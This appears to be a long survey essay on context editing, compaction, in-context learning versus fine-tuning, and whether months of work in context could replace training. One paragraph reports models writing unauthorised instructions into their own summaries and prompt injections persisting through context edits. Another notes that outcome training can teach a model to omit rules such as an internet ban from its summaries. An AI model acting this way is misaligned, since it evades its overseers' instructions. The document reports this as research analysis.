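A recursive model controls what it reads, but everything it reads and does still accumulates in its context. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, let the model edit that context directly. Their system, from Meta, the University of Washington and MIT, mirrors the context in a file that the model can change with ordinary programming commands. The next step starts from the changed version. In one run, a model directing several helpers kept a scoreboard of their progress and updated it 163 times, while its context stayed between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. In another, the model wrote a loop that replaced old search results with a one-line note of what it had searched for.

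After an edit, the system normally has to recompute everything that follows, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. For a 20,000-token context, Shao and colleagues calculate that an edit in the middle makes the step take about four times as much computation, and an edit at the start 7.7 times as much. In most of their tests, the method still used less computation overall than ordinary summaries.

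| Test | Model | Context limit | Editing | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | Qwen3.6-27B | 32,000 | 59.4 | about 53 |
| EdgeBench (12-hour programming tasks) | Qwen3.6-27B | 32,000 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| EdgeBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32,000 | 51.0 | 42.3 |
| EdgeBench | Qwen3.6-27B | 128,000 | 47.3 | 47.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, both methods trained | Qwen3.5-9B | about 28,000 | 42.5 | 42.1 |

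Editing clearly helps when space is tight, especially with a strong model. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, editing no longer led in score, but it used 36% less computation than summaries. An agent that let its context fill up stopped improving within the first two of the twelve hours, even with the larger limit. These limits are small compared with current windows, so the results don't settle whether editing would beat a plain context of a million tokens.

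The last row of the table shows the result after reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward for each correct answer, plus a bonus if it used less computation than other correct attempts at the same question. Training raised the score with editing from 28.8% to 42.5%. Some of the gain may come from the set-up, because the same model scored 39.9% without this training in a separate experiment with a slightly different context limit and number of steps.

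Giving a model control over its context also creates a security problem. An instruction that enters the context, whether from a malicious web page or from the model itself, can remain through every later edit. Shao and colleagues cite a September 2026 OpenAI report describing models that wrote unauthorised instructions into their own summaries, which then affected how they did the task.

### Claude Fable 5 and its notes

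Notes in files can also outlast a single session. In June 2026, Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which the player starts again with a basic deck after every defeat, and let it keep notes in persistent files. The notes improved its play three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often.

Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, so both improvements could be small in absolute terms. It also doesn't compare the notes with keeping the full record of earlier games in context. But the two models had the same kind of storage, and the stronger one gained more from it. How much a model gains from notes therefore depends on how well it writes and uses them, which seems to be improving as models improve.

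### What text keeps and what it drops

Facts and decisions are the easiest to carry over into a summary. "The client's deadline is 4 March" and "we rejected the second supplier because of the warranty" each take one sentence, and a reader who wasn't there can act on them. If a summary loses them, the model selected poorly, and a better prompt or a longer summary could fix that. The same is true of the working instructions that went missing in Salle and colleagues' sessions, because the users had already put them into words.

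Know-how can be harder to preserve. Suppose an assistant has seen a client react to three hundred video edits, and summarises the reactions by writing that the client likes fast cuts but wants pauses after jokes. The assistant could probably predict the next reaction better with all three hundred examples in its context than with this summary, because the examples also show how long a pause should be, which jokes deserve one and when the client makes exceptions. Compaction discards the examples and keeps only what the model noticed and managed to describe.

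There is some indirect evidence that the text of a summary contains less information than the model had worked out. Shao and colleagues describe Memento, a 2026 method that deletes a finished stretch of reasoning but keeps its summary, along with the keys and values the model computed for the summary while the reasoning was still in context. These keys and values contained useful information from the deleted text. Ordinary compaction loses this information because the model has to recompute the keys and values from the summary's text alone.

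However, a good deal of know-how can be written down. Shao and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 study transcripts of Qwen3.6-27B managing its context badly and write instructions for Qwen. In a task that required storing long values and returning them exactly, the instructions raised Qwen's accuracy on new examples from 38.3% to 74.2%. Notes can also contain examples. The assistant could keep the client's ten most telling reactions and learn from them again in each new context. If the full record were in an external store, it could choose different examples for each job. This wouldn't recover everything, but text can carry more than it first appears to.

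### Learning what to write down

People who expect notes and context to suffice in practice also reply that nobody needs to specify what a good summary contains. If training rewards a model for finishing long tasks that include compaction, the model will learn to write summaries that help. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains a model this way, so that it learns both to write summaries and to work from them. Because the same model writes and reads the summaries, it can also learn to leave out whatever it would work out again anyway.

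The experiments support this reply. Training more than tripled Memex(RL)'s success rate. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the agent with ordinary summaries also improved, from 34.7% to 42.1%, while using 45% less computation.

But the final outcome is a weak signal about any single summary, because a run may succeed despite bad summaries or fail despite good ones. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the effect of one compaction depends on many later actions and possibly on further compactions, and it adds a separate training signal that evaluates each compaction directly. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. To learn from outcomes that a remark in the first month will matter in the fifth, a model would need training tasks that last that long, or shorter tasks that reward the same habits. The longest programming runs in Shao and colleagues' tests lasted just over a day, and those were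 for evaluation, not training.

Outcome training also teaches a model to keep only what affects the reward. If the reward depends only on whether a program passes its tests, a summary that omits a ban on using the internet won't lower the reward and may even raise it. A designer would have to penalise the model during training for breaking such rules, and for ignoring a client's preferences about how the work gets done.

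## Learning from examples in context compared with training on them

Compaction discards most of the examples a model has seen, but a model with a long enough window can keep them and learn from them directly. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small dataset. In experiments that give a model the same material both ways, learning in context mostly works better when there is little material, but fine-tuning can work better when there is a lot.

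### Thousands of labelled examples

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, compared learning from examples in context with training on them, using five tasks in which a model must choose the right label for a short text. In one task, Banking-77, the model reads a customer's message to a bank and picks one of 77 labels, such as "top up failed". An example takes about 20 to 30 tokens, so thousands fit in a window of 80,000 tokens.

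In a version of Llama 2 with such a window, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. The researchers also tried using a keyword search to pick examples similar to each new question. The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, with random examples and with similar ones.

| Task | Labels | 4,000-token window, random | 4,000, similar | 80,000, random | 80,000, similar |
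| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 94.3 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 83.9 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 93.2 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 93.8 |

On four of the five tasks, the small window with similar examples beat the large window with random ones. Choosing similar examples matters less as the context fills up. On Banking-77, its advantage over random selection in the same window shrank from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 points with 1,500. A long context is also practical because the model can process one fixed set of examples once and reuse the KV cache for every question.

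With few examples, in-context learning was generally more accurate than fine-tuning a LoRA adapter, and on most tasks the adapter remained less accurate even when trained on more examples. Fine-tuning all of the weights gave the highest accuracy on most tasks, but only with far more examples than fit in the window. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat in-context learning with the same number of examples.

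A fine-tuned model takes less compute to run because it processes only the question. Putting a thousand examples from Banking-77 in the context adds about 27,000 tokens that the model must attend to for each question. Bertsch and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to putting 1,000 in the context, even if the accuracy is similar.

Stronger models gained less from the extra examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B improved on Clinic-150, but their gains levelled off early, and some of the improvement came from learning which labels exist. On tasks this simple, a capable model may have little left to learn long before its context window is full.

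### Mostly a matter of looking things up

In a model with full attention, each example can attend to all earlier ones, so the model could in principle combine thousands of examples into a general rule before it reaches the question. Bertsch and colleagues tested whether this happens by removing most of the attention between examples. They divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block. The question could still attend to every example.

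On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of the accuracy of full attention. Blocks of fewer than ten reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so examples must attend to some neighbours but not to distant ones. The researchers conclude that additional examples help mainly by making it more likely that one of them is similar to the question.

This finding makes the rising accuracy weaker evidence that a long context could replace training. To learn lessons that build on one another, a model must connect distant parts of the record. These classification tasks didn't require that, so good scores on them don't show that models can do it.

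The order of the examples also matters. Random reshuffling had little effect in long contexts, but when Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 examples from Clinic-150 by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. This matters for real work because records are often grouped in a similar way. An assistant might spend one week on invoices and the next on complaints.

### Using a fact in a new way

A model that has learned a fact should be able to draw conclusions from it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), using facts that couldn't have been in the model's training data.

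One dataset describes fictional celebrities. For some of them, the name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by the title of a film she directed. In the test, the model is given a description and has to choose the matching name from four options. With the whole dataset in its context, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same texts, its accuracy was near zero, which is worse than random guessing. It tended to choose names that had followed a description during training, whatever the question was.

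A likely explanation is that fine-tuning makes each token more probable given the tokens before it. Training on text that gives the name first makes the description more probable after the name, but doesn't make the name more probable after the description. When the text is in the context, the model can match the description in the question to the one in the text and find the name next to it.

In-context learning had a smaller advantage when the facts compared things with invented names ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), and a large one for syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements into a third. The researchers then built a richer dataset of 2,200 short articles describing 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words for everything. In-context learning still did better overall, but fine-tuning now scored above chance on reversed facts. The other articles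 probably helped, because a fact about eagles having wings can support the link between eagles and birds in both directions. Neither method did well on categories for which the articles gave only one fact.

For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only one document in eight into the context, because the articles repeated some facts and longer contexts caused interference. In-context learning did better with this fraction of the material, but the researchers had to keep the context short to get that result.

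### Training on what the model concludes in context

Lampinen and colleagues also combined the two approaches. Before fine-tuning, they gave a model the material in context and had it write rephrasings and reversals of each sentence, as well as inferences connecting each document to the rest of the dataset. They then added these texts to the fine-tuning data.

This nearly closed the gap on the celebrity test, and on several other tests the fine-tuned model did better than the model with the material in context. The synthetic conversations used to train cartridges serve a similar purpose.

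*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) relies on in-context learning even more directly. It uses context distillation, with the same model, given a demonstration in its context, as the teacher. Training takes about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, and according to the paper, the method depends critically on how well the original model learns in context. In the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposes that a model could make more targeted weight changes, and so forget less about other tasks, if it has inferred from its context which task it is doing.

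With these methods, better in-context learning makes training on experience more effective. A company whose models learned well from long contexts would therefore have a reason to train on those contexts too.

### Why attention to the right passage gets diluted

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, measured how accuracy changes with context length when the relevant information stays the same. In one test, models had to find a one-line bug in a code repository, surrounded by 5 to 10,000 lines of other code. In the other, they had to find a single error in a log of 25 to 500 bank transactions. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with up to eight billion weights fell sharply as the text grew. Letting the models reason in writing first helped with short texts but made almost no difference at the longest lengths.

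Code and bank logs are harder than a text in which only one token matches the query, because many lines resemble the right one. Suppose $m$ other tokens have scores at most $\Delta$ below that of the target. Bansal and colleagues prove that the target's share of attention is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a lead of 2, the target gets at most 0.7% of the attention when there are 1,000 such tokens, and less than 0.1% when there are 10,000. If the number of similar tokens grows in proportion to the text and the lead stays the same, the target's share shrinks towards zero. The lead has to grow with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase, to guarantee the target a fixed share against any set of competitors. The proof doesn't rule out achieving this through training.

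Bansal and colleagues also argue that written reasoning can't solve the problem. They correctly point out that each token the model writes picks up information from the target only in proportion to its attention to the target, so if no token attends strongly to the target, further tokens can't pass the information on. But their conclusion that any successful method must change the match between queries and keys, rather than generate more tokens, is too strong. Every new token has its own query, and a model that writes "check whether the balance ever goes negative" may well produce a query that matches the right line better. The experiments show only that small models rarely managed this in long texts.

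### A few gradient steps on the query weights

Their solution is a form of test-time training that changes only the weights that produce the queries:

1. The model reads the whole text once and stores the KV cache.
2. The system picks a short random span of the text.
3. It measures how well the model predicts the span using the stored cache.
4. It takes one gradient step on the query weights and repeats from step 2 with a new span.
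5. The model answers the question with the adjusted queries.

Because the keys and values stay fixed, the model doesn't have to reread the full text. Updating all the weights would invalidate the cached keys and values after every step. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, for a text of 100,000 tokens, one such step takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens.

A simplified case shows why the steps help. Suppose the loss is just the negative logarithm of the target's attention share. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the query $q$ to

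$$q+\frac{\eta}{\sqrt d}\,(k_*-\bar k)$$

where $k_*$ is the target's key and $\bar k$ is the average of all keys, weighted by the attention they currently get. The query moves towards the target and away from whatever has been distracting the model. Since the method changes the weights that produce all the queries, later queries of a similar kind move too.

The formula also implies that the step does very little when most of the attention goes to near-copies of the target, because $\bar k$ is then almost the same as $k_*$. The training spans are also random, so the updates don't target the user's question and can only make the model better at finding information in this particular text.

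The method raised Qwen3-4B's average score by 12.6 points on parts of LongBench v2 and by 14.1 points on parts of ZeroScrolls, another collection of long-text tasks. It consistently did better than written reasoning that used the same amount of computation. The method by Ouyang and colleagues, which updates MLPs instead of queries, also improved answers about text the model could already attend to. So in both cases, the models had the information available but didn't make full use of it. These results also weaken the idea that a longer window makes weight updates unnecessary, although the updates here are temporary and apply to only one text.

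### Following new rules and discovering them

Labels and invented facts are simple to learn. The material in CL-bench is closer to what a new employee might have to study, and the best of ten models solved 23.7% of the tasks. Dou and colleagues count a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion on a list, and the lists average 16.6 criteria. A model that met each criterion with an independent probability of 92% would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. A model with a low score may therefore have learned much of the material, but not reliably enough to do the job.

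The errors suggest that the models still often learned incompletely. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the context and 62% misapplied it (an answer can do both). Stronger models ignored material less often than weaker ones but misapplied it about as often. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

In most CL-bench tasks, the context states the rules outright. In about a seventh of the contexts, the model has to work them out from experimental data, observations or a simulated environment. The ten models averaged 11.8% on tasks with these contexts, about six points lower than on the rest. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced each requirement for a correct answer to its source in the context. Explicit statements accounted for 71.6% of the requirements and implicit examples for 2.0%. CL-bench therefore mostly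 tests whether models can follow unfamiliar instructions. Experience on a job consists largely of observations, so CL-bench results may overstate how well the models would learn from a record of that experience. The same paper tried twelve methods for improving the use of context and found limited gains over giving the model the full text.

Scores also fell as inputs got longer, by more than 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Length may not be the only cause, because the contexts that require discovering a rule are about twice as long as those that explain a subject, and they are also harder for other reasons.

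These scores are from February 2026 and don't include current models. A companion test, CL-bench Life, gives some idea of how later models perform. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page describes its 405 tasks, which are based on everyday messages, scattered notes and activity records. According to BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, twelve models solved 14.5% of the tasks on average, and GPT-5.5 did best with 22.2%.

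### Several tasks in succession

An assistant also has to remember one task while learning the next. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* by putting several Markov chain tasks in the context. In a Markov chain, the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before. For some language models, spreading out the practice on a task improved retention, and there was a best spacing, as there is for people. Transformers retained more than the recurrent designs Mamba and RWKV. Bertsch and colleagues found that sorting examples by label hurt performance. Together, these results suggest that a system might learn more from a record of work if it mixed the entries instead of keeping them in their original order.

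*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. GEPA and ACE leave the weights alone and keep improving a written prompt. Most of the others change weights, including SDFT, a version of self-distillation in which the model's previous version is the teacher, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The best method depended on what changed:

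- When the model learned three unrelated tasks in a row, GEPA gained almost 40% on financial questions and then lost nearly all of it while learning biology. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting level.
- When facts on Wikipedia changed from month to month, GEPA was best at learning the new ones, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some of the changes without this damage.
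- When the model had to predict from company reports whether a share price would rise, GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years. SDFT improved to about 62%, but fewer future years remained to test as training went on, so that figure is uncertain.

The paper concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these situations. This is good evidence against relying on a short written summary of what the model has learned. It is weaker evidence against relying on long contexts, because none of the eight methods keeps all the examples in context. If all the changed Wikipedia facts had been in its context, the model could have looked them up and left everything else unchanged.

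Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did test full histories. (Their benchmark is also abbreviated to CL-Bench but is unrelated to the one by Dou and colleagues.) Each of its six tasks is a series of similar problems with something hidden to discover. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and scores higher the fewer queries it needs. Halfway through, the tables change. The researchers run each system once with its memory and once with a fresh start for every problem, and calculate

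$$\text{gain}=\frac{r_{\text{memory}}-r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}}-r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where each $r$ is an average reward and $r_{\text{max}}$ is the highest possible one. A gain of 100% would mean that experience took the system all the way to a perfect score.

| How the system keeps its experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
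| Coding agent with automatic compaction | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Search over extracted memories (Mem0) | – | 20.2% |
| Notes the model writes itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| List of lessons (ACE) | – | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues emphasise that the plain history beat the dedicated memory systems, but the lead is small and some of it is noise. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, GPT-5.4 with notes gains 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper, and compaction matches the full history for Sonnet 4.6. A more robust result is that even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, over series of 12 to 120 problems. It gained almost nothing from experience on patient studies, a shared codebase and poker. The benchmark doesn't yet include results for any method that changes weights.

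### Trial and error with frozen weights

In the poker task, the opponent has fixed weaknesses that a player can discover only by playing. Reinforcement learning normally changes a model's weights, but *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) showed that a model can also learn by trial and error in context.

The method first runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and records everything it does, from its first clumsy attempts to its best play. It then trains a transformer on these records to predict each action $a_t$ from the observations $o$, actions and rewards $r$ before it, by maximising

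$$\sum_t\log P(a_t\mid o_1,a_1,r_1,\dots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},r_{t-1},o_t)$$

A model can be trained to predict the next action in records of a learning algorithm's play. Its context has to span several attempts so that it includes some of the algorithm's improvement. Because play improves over the course of each record, the model can only predict the next action well if it predicts play slightly better than what is already in its context. Once trained, it can start a task with an empty history, act, read its own results and improve without any change to its weights. It also needed less experience than the algorithm that produced the records.

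A frozen model can therefore improve by trial and error. But it learned how to improve from records of learning in similar environments, so its success there doesn't show that it could improve at something very different. People can test this with general-purpose language models by giving them games the models were probably never trained to play.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports such a test with *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card game. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played it up to 30 times with the rulebook, a card database and their own notes. Epoch AI told them that only the last fifth of the games would count, so they had good reason to experiment early. The models' scores didn't improve. They tried few of the possible decks, although deck choice can double the achievable score. Advice from an experienced player added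 only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, so poor notes weren't the only problem. Epoch AI later found a larger effect with more specific advice.

Three months later, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. This shows that current models can be very good at the game, but it doesn't show that they get better with practice, because a model could find a card like that by reading the database before its first game.

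*EdgeBench* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It has 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours with continuous feedback, and ByteDance Seed, the research group behind it, reports that agents steadily improved their results over roughly 38,000 hours of such work. The results probably differ because an agent that keeps its best program and tries variations on it can raise its score without learning anything general. In a card game, every attempt starts from the beginning, so only what the player has learned carries over. To test whether an agent has learned something general, researchers could give it a new but related task after its 12 hours and compare it with an agent that starts fresh.

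### Does in-context learning hold up as the context grows?

For the models in these experiments, it doesn't. Bansal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they kept the relevant information the same and added only surrounding text. The interference that Lampinen and colleagues found supports the same conclusion, as do the rising errors of the two small models that learned artificial languages from examples.

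The rising accuracy in the experiments by Bertsch and colleagues is compatible with this, because each added example might resemble the question, and this benefit outweighed the harm from a longer text. Most entries in a record of months of work have nothing to do with a given question, so whether including more of the record helps depends on how much of it is relevant and how well the model ignores the rest.

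How large the loss is in current models is uncertain. Most of these experiments used small or older models and fewer than 100,000 tokens, and the strongest models have since become much better at finding passages in long texts. But finding passages may not be the main obstacle. The best models on CL-bench failed most tasks even with contexts of about 10,000 tokens, and Byrnes's objection is about building knowledge rather than finding it.

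Learning in context works better than fine-tuning when a model has few examples, when it must use a fact in a way the text doesn't spell out, or when facts change often and old ones must stay intact. For example, an assistant should keep a client's new address in its context. Fine-tuning works better when there are far more examples than fit in the window, and it saves money when the model will use the same skill many thousands of times. It may also be better at learning weak patterns spread across a lot of data, though the share price experiment is weak evidence for this. For facts that a model will need often and in many forms, the strongest results come from having it draw conclusions in context and then training it on those conclusions.

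None of these experiments compares a strong model given a million tokens of experience in context with the same model trained on those tokens. A convincing comparison would also need later lessons that depend on earlier ones, because a model can solve most of the tasks used so far by looking up a similar example.

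## Could months of work in the context replace training?

Nobody has yet put months of real work into a model's context and measured what the model learned from it, so people who disagree about whether this could replace training argue from shorter experiments, arithmetic and thought experiments. They often mix up two disputes. One is whether anyone can build a context that long in which a model still works well. The other is whether such a context would make the model as good at a job as a person with six months' experience. Steven Byrnes, for example, could accept a perfect ten-billion-token window and still expect the model to fall short.

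### The video editor

Both disputes come up in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*. Patel employs video editors, who over many months learn what his audience likes, what he likes, and which trade-offs he prefers. He asked when an AI system would be able to learn on the job what an editor knows after six months.

Amodei first described a system that wouldn't need months of learning. It would use a computer as a person does, go through Patel's old interviews and the history of his edits, read what viewers wrote about the interviews, ask him and his staff questions, and then do the job. Amodei said this depended on several things, including getting models to use a computer reliably enough.

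Patel replied that even good computer use wouldn't let him hand over the job. He had tried having models pick the best clips from a transcript, a task that needs only text. Their work was about a seven out of ten, and he had no way to help them improve over time as he would with an employee.

Amodei then pointed to programming. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have many complaints, but he rarely hears that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel thought this was because a codebase serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took that as support for his view, arguing that if a model can read the codebase and then do what a new developer needs six months to learn, the context has replaced learning on the job.

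I think both points hold. Context can replace months of learning when the knowledge exists in a form the model can read. A codebase is unusually complete, because the program's behaviour follows from it and a model can test its understanding by running the code. A history of edits is less complete, because it shows which cuts Patel accepted but perhaps not the ones he rejected or his reasons. Better record-keeping could fix some of this. Epoch AI also says that learning from giant contexts would require companies to digitise more of what happens at work and share it with the models.

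Amodei said that broad training and the in-context learning that models already have "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He didn't claim that long contexts were necessary. He said a million tokens can be days of human learning, which is about right for reading, since a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words and would take 50 hours to read at 250 words per minute. He also gave Anthropic a good chance of solving continual learning within one or two years, and longer context was one of several ideas for doing so. His hunch, at roughly even odds, was that AI would match a video editor with six months' experience within one to two years, or maybe one to three.

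### How many tokens six months would take

How much experience fits in a context window depends heavily on the form of the record. Epoch AI estimates that a screen recording, at 250 tokens per image and two images per second, produces 500 tokens per second and fills a million-token window in about 33 minutes. Ten billion tokens would hold about eight months of continuous recording, or nearly three years of work for someone who works eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

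Text takes far less space. Epoch AI estimates 100,000 tokens a day, rounded up from 30,000 for reading and 60,000 for six hours of thinking in words at the speed of speech. That is about 35 million tokens a year, including weekends. If reading alone were enough, 500 days would fit in 15 million tokens.

The table applies these rates to six months of work, counted as 125 eight-hour days. It uses the smallest KV cache in Singh's comparison, 0.07 megabytes per token, and Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, although that model doesn't accept inputs this long.

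| What the record contains | Tokens | KV cache | Price of reading it once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text the person reads | 3.75 million | 0.26 TB | $30 |
| Reading and inner speech | 12.5 million | 0.9 TB | $100 |
| Screen, two images per second | 1.8 billion | 126 TB | $14,400 |

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 graphics processors, has about 14 terabytes of fast memory. The text record with inner speech would fit in a small part of one rack, while the screen record would need nine racks for a single user. Some advertised context windows are already nearly long enough for the text record. So people who expect six months of context soon and people who think that's absurd may agree about the hardware and disagree about whether text is enough.

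For the video editor, suppose Patel records one three-hour interview a week. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay Patel published in June 2026, puts an hour of video at about a million tokens, so 26 interviews make 78 million tokens of footage. The transcripts, at 125 words per minute, come to 780,000 tokens and would fit in a current window. A model might be able to learn from them which topics Patel finds boring, but they wouldn't help it with Amodei's example of an edit, cutting a moment when he scratches his head.

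A system could also keep the transcripts and add footage only where Patel commented on an edit. Three hundred comments with 20 seconds of video each would take three million tokens at Epoch AI's rate. This greatly reduces the number of tokens but, as usual with selection, the system must choose footage before anyone knows what will matter. The moments Patel let pass without comment are also evidence of his taste, and their footage would be left out.

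These estimates describe a person's experience, but an AI agent may produce much more text. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the GPT models compacted a 160,000-token context 15 to 28 times per run, which implies that a single project used roughly two to four million tokens. An agent that kept everything it read and wrote over six months could need far more than 12.5 million tokens, even without images.

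### Can long contexts be made to work?

Patel doubted that longer contexts were only an engineering problem. He said context windows had grown quickly until GPT-4 Turbo reached 128,000 tokens in 2023, then stayed in roughly that range for two years. He had also heard that models got worse at taking everything into account in much longer contexts. Amodei blamed this decline on training models with short contexts and then serving them with long ones.

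The later evidence favours Amodei's view up to about a million tokens. Scores at that length rose quickly during 2026, sometimes between two models with the same advertised window. Much of the earlier loss was therefore not a fixed limit. There is much less evidence at 12 million tokens and almost none at 1.8 billion, where a record could contain far more passages that are easily confused with one another.

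In the interview, Patel raised another difficulty with training at these lengths. The longer the training contexts are, the fewer of them a developer can use with the same computing budget. One record of 12.5 million tokens uses as many tokens as 125 records of 100,000, and with full attention the long record takes even more compute than the 125 shorter ones combined. The training data is therefore less varied, and models learn to handle new situations from varied data.

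Time may be a tighter limit than chips. Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who points out that the longer models work, the longer researchers wait for results. Researchers can run several experiments at once, but they often need one set of results before choosing the next experiments. Brown considers this the strongest case for long timelines. A simulated client could answer in seconds, which would shorten a six-month exercise to days, but the model would then learn to adapt to simulated clients. Training with real clients would take as long as they take to watch and react.

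In his June essay, Patel drew a stronger conclusion from Amodei's remark about training and serving. He argued that if training on short contexts doesn't prepare a model for long ones, it is hard to see how training on office tasks would prepare it to build a business from scratch. He acknowledged that he might be reading too much into the remark. I think he is, because a model can fail at unfamiliar lengths for reasons unrelated to its general ability, such as position angles it didn't see in training. Zhang and colleagues also found that a search strategy learned on 64,000 tokens still worked at a million, though only on a narrow task.

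### Why Byrnes thinks no context would suffice

Byrnes's argument is about what happens when all of this works. It has four steps:

1. Learning creates new ways of thinking as well as storing information. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, reached expert play through self-play, without human games to copy. Each thing such a system learns also makes further learning possible.
2. Systems like this learn by changing their weights, often millions of times. The changes last, and there is room for a great many of them.
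3. A language model with frozen weights can hold what it learns only in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. To learn in the same way, it would have to imitate inside those activations another network whose weights are changing.
4. A transformer can't do this over millions of changes. More context gives it more information to work with, but doesn't remove the limit.

Byrnes illustrates the third and fourth steps with a program that learns an Atari game from scratch. Suppose a transformer is trained on a million rounds of the program's learning to predict the program's next move. Its weights are then frozen, and it has to continue as the program would have. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible algorithm would find the program's learning rule and run it, but a real transformer can only find the closest match within what its fixed computation can do.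 Byrnes thinks this match would imitate the program at a given stage of learning, but not how it keeps improving.

Byrnes also gives a human example. A model may be good at imitating Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he argues that it can't go through the changes that turn one into the other, at least not in a way that would carry over to years of building a field that isn't in the training data. He accepts that activations can imitate a small number of weight updates, so his objection depends on how much learning is involved. He also says his argument doesn't show that language models are stupid or can't become superintelligent.

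One reason months of work in the context might not replace training is that information in a transformer moves from lower layers to higher ones. If a model forms a new concept in layer 20 while reading page 10, later tokens can use it only from layer 21 upwards. A concept built on that one must form in a still higher layer, so a model with 32 layers soon runs out of layers. Weight updates can avoid this by making a frequently used concept available in the early layers.

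The model can also build on a new concept by writing it down, because later tokens can then process those words from the first layer. It can develop a long series of ideas this way, each building on the last, but it has to put each one into text. Byrnes thinks that adding 10,000 steps of written reasoning makes no difference to his argument. That seems too quick to me, because human science also depends on writing ideas down so that people can build on them. The written reasoning would make a difference if the necessary concepts could be put into words and the model could learn them quickly by reading.

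### The textbook test

Byrnes applies this argument to a wholly new science, using the example of a textbook placed in a frozen model's context. He asks whether the model could then understand, criticise and extend the field, and answers "absolutely not". He concludes that longer contexts alone wouldn't let a sealed data centre of AI systems produce a century's worth of new science.

This prediction goes beyond the four steps, which concern a long process of discovery, because the textbook already contains the results. People can read in a year what others took centuries to discover. The model would fail only if just understanding the new field required more change than its activations allow. That may be true, but the Atari example doesn't show it.

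The test is also hard to run, because we don't have a wholly new science and an invented one might be too similar to existing ones. Many contexts in CL-bench, for example, resemble familiar laws and programming languages. If models did well on such material, Byrnes could say that it wasn't new enough. A better test would use a series of invented fields that differ more and more from the training data, with textbooks of equal length. If his argument is right, performance with the textbook in context would fall as the fields became less familiar, while performance after weight updates on enough practice material would fall less.

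A recent result in mathematics shows how much a model can do, but it doesn't settle this question. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. If its weights stayed fixed during the run, as they normally do when people use a model, then a model can reason at great length and with originality without updating its weights. But Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry, and Byrnes's claim is about new fields. Patel replies that the systems solved the problem anyway, which suggests that many valuable jobs don't require the ability Byrnes has in mind.

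### Is learning in context a form of Bayesian inference?

One reply to Byrnes rests on the conjectures that gradient descent, with the right settings, approximates Bayesian inference and that in-context learning does too. If both approximate the same ideal way of learning, it isn't obvious why only one of them should be able to build new knowledge.

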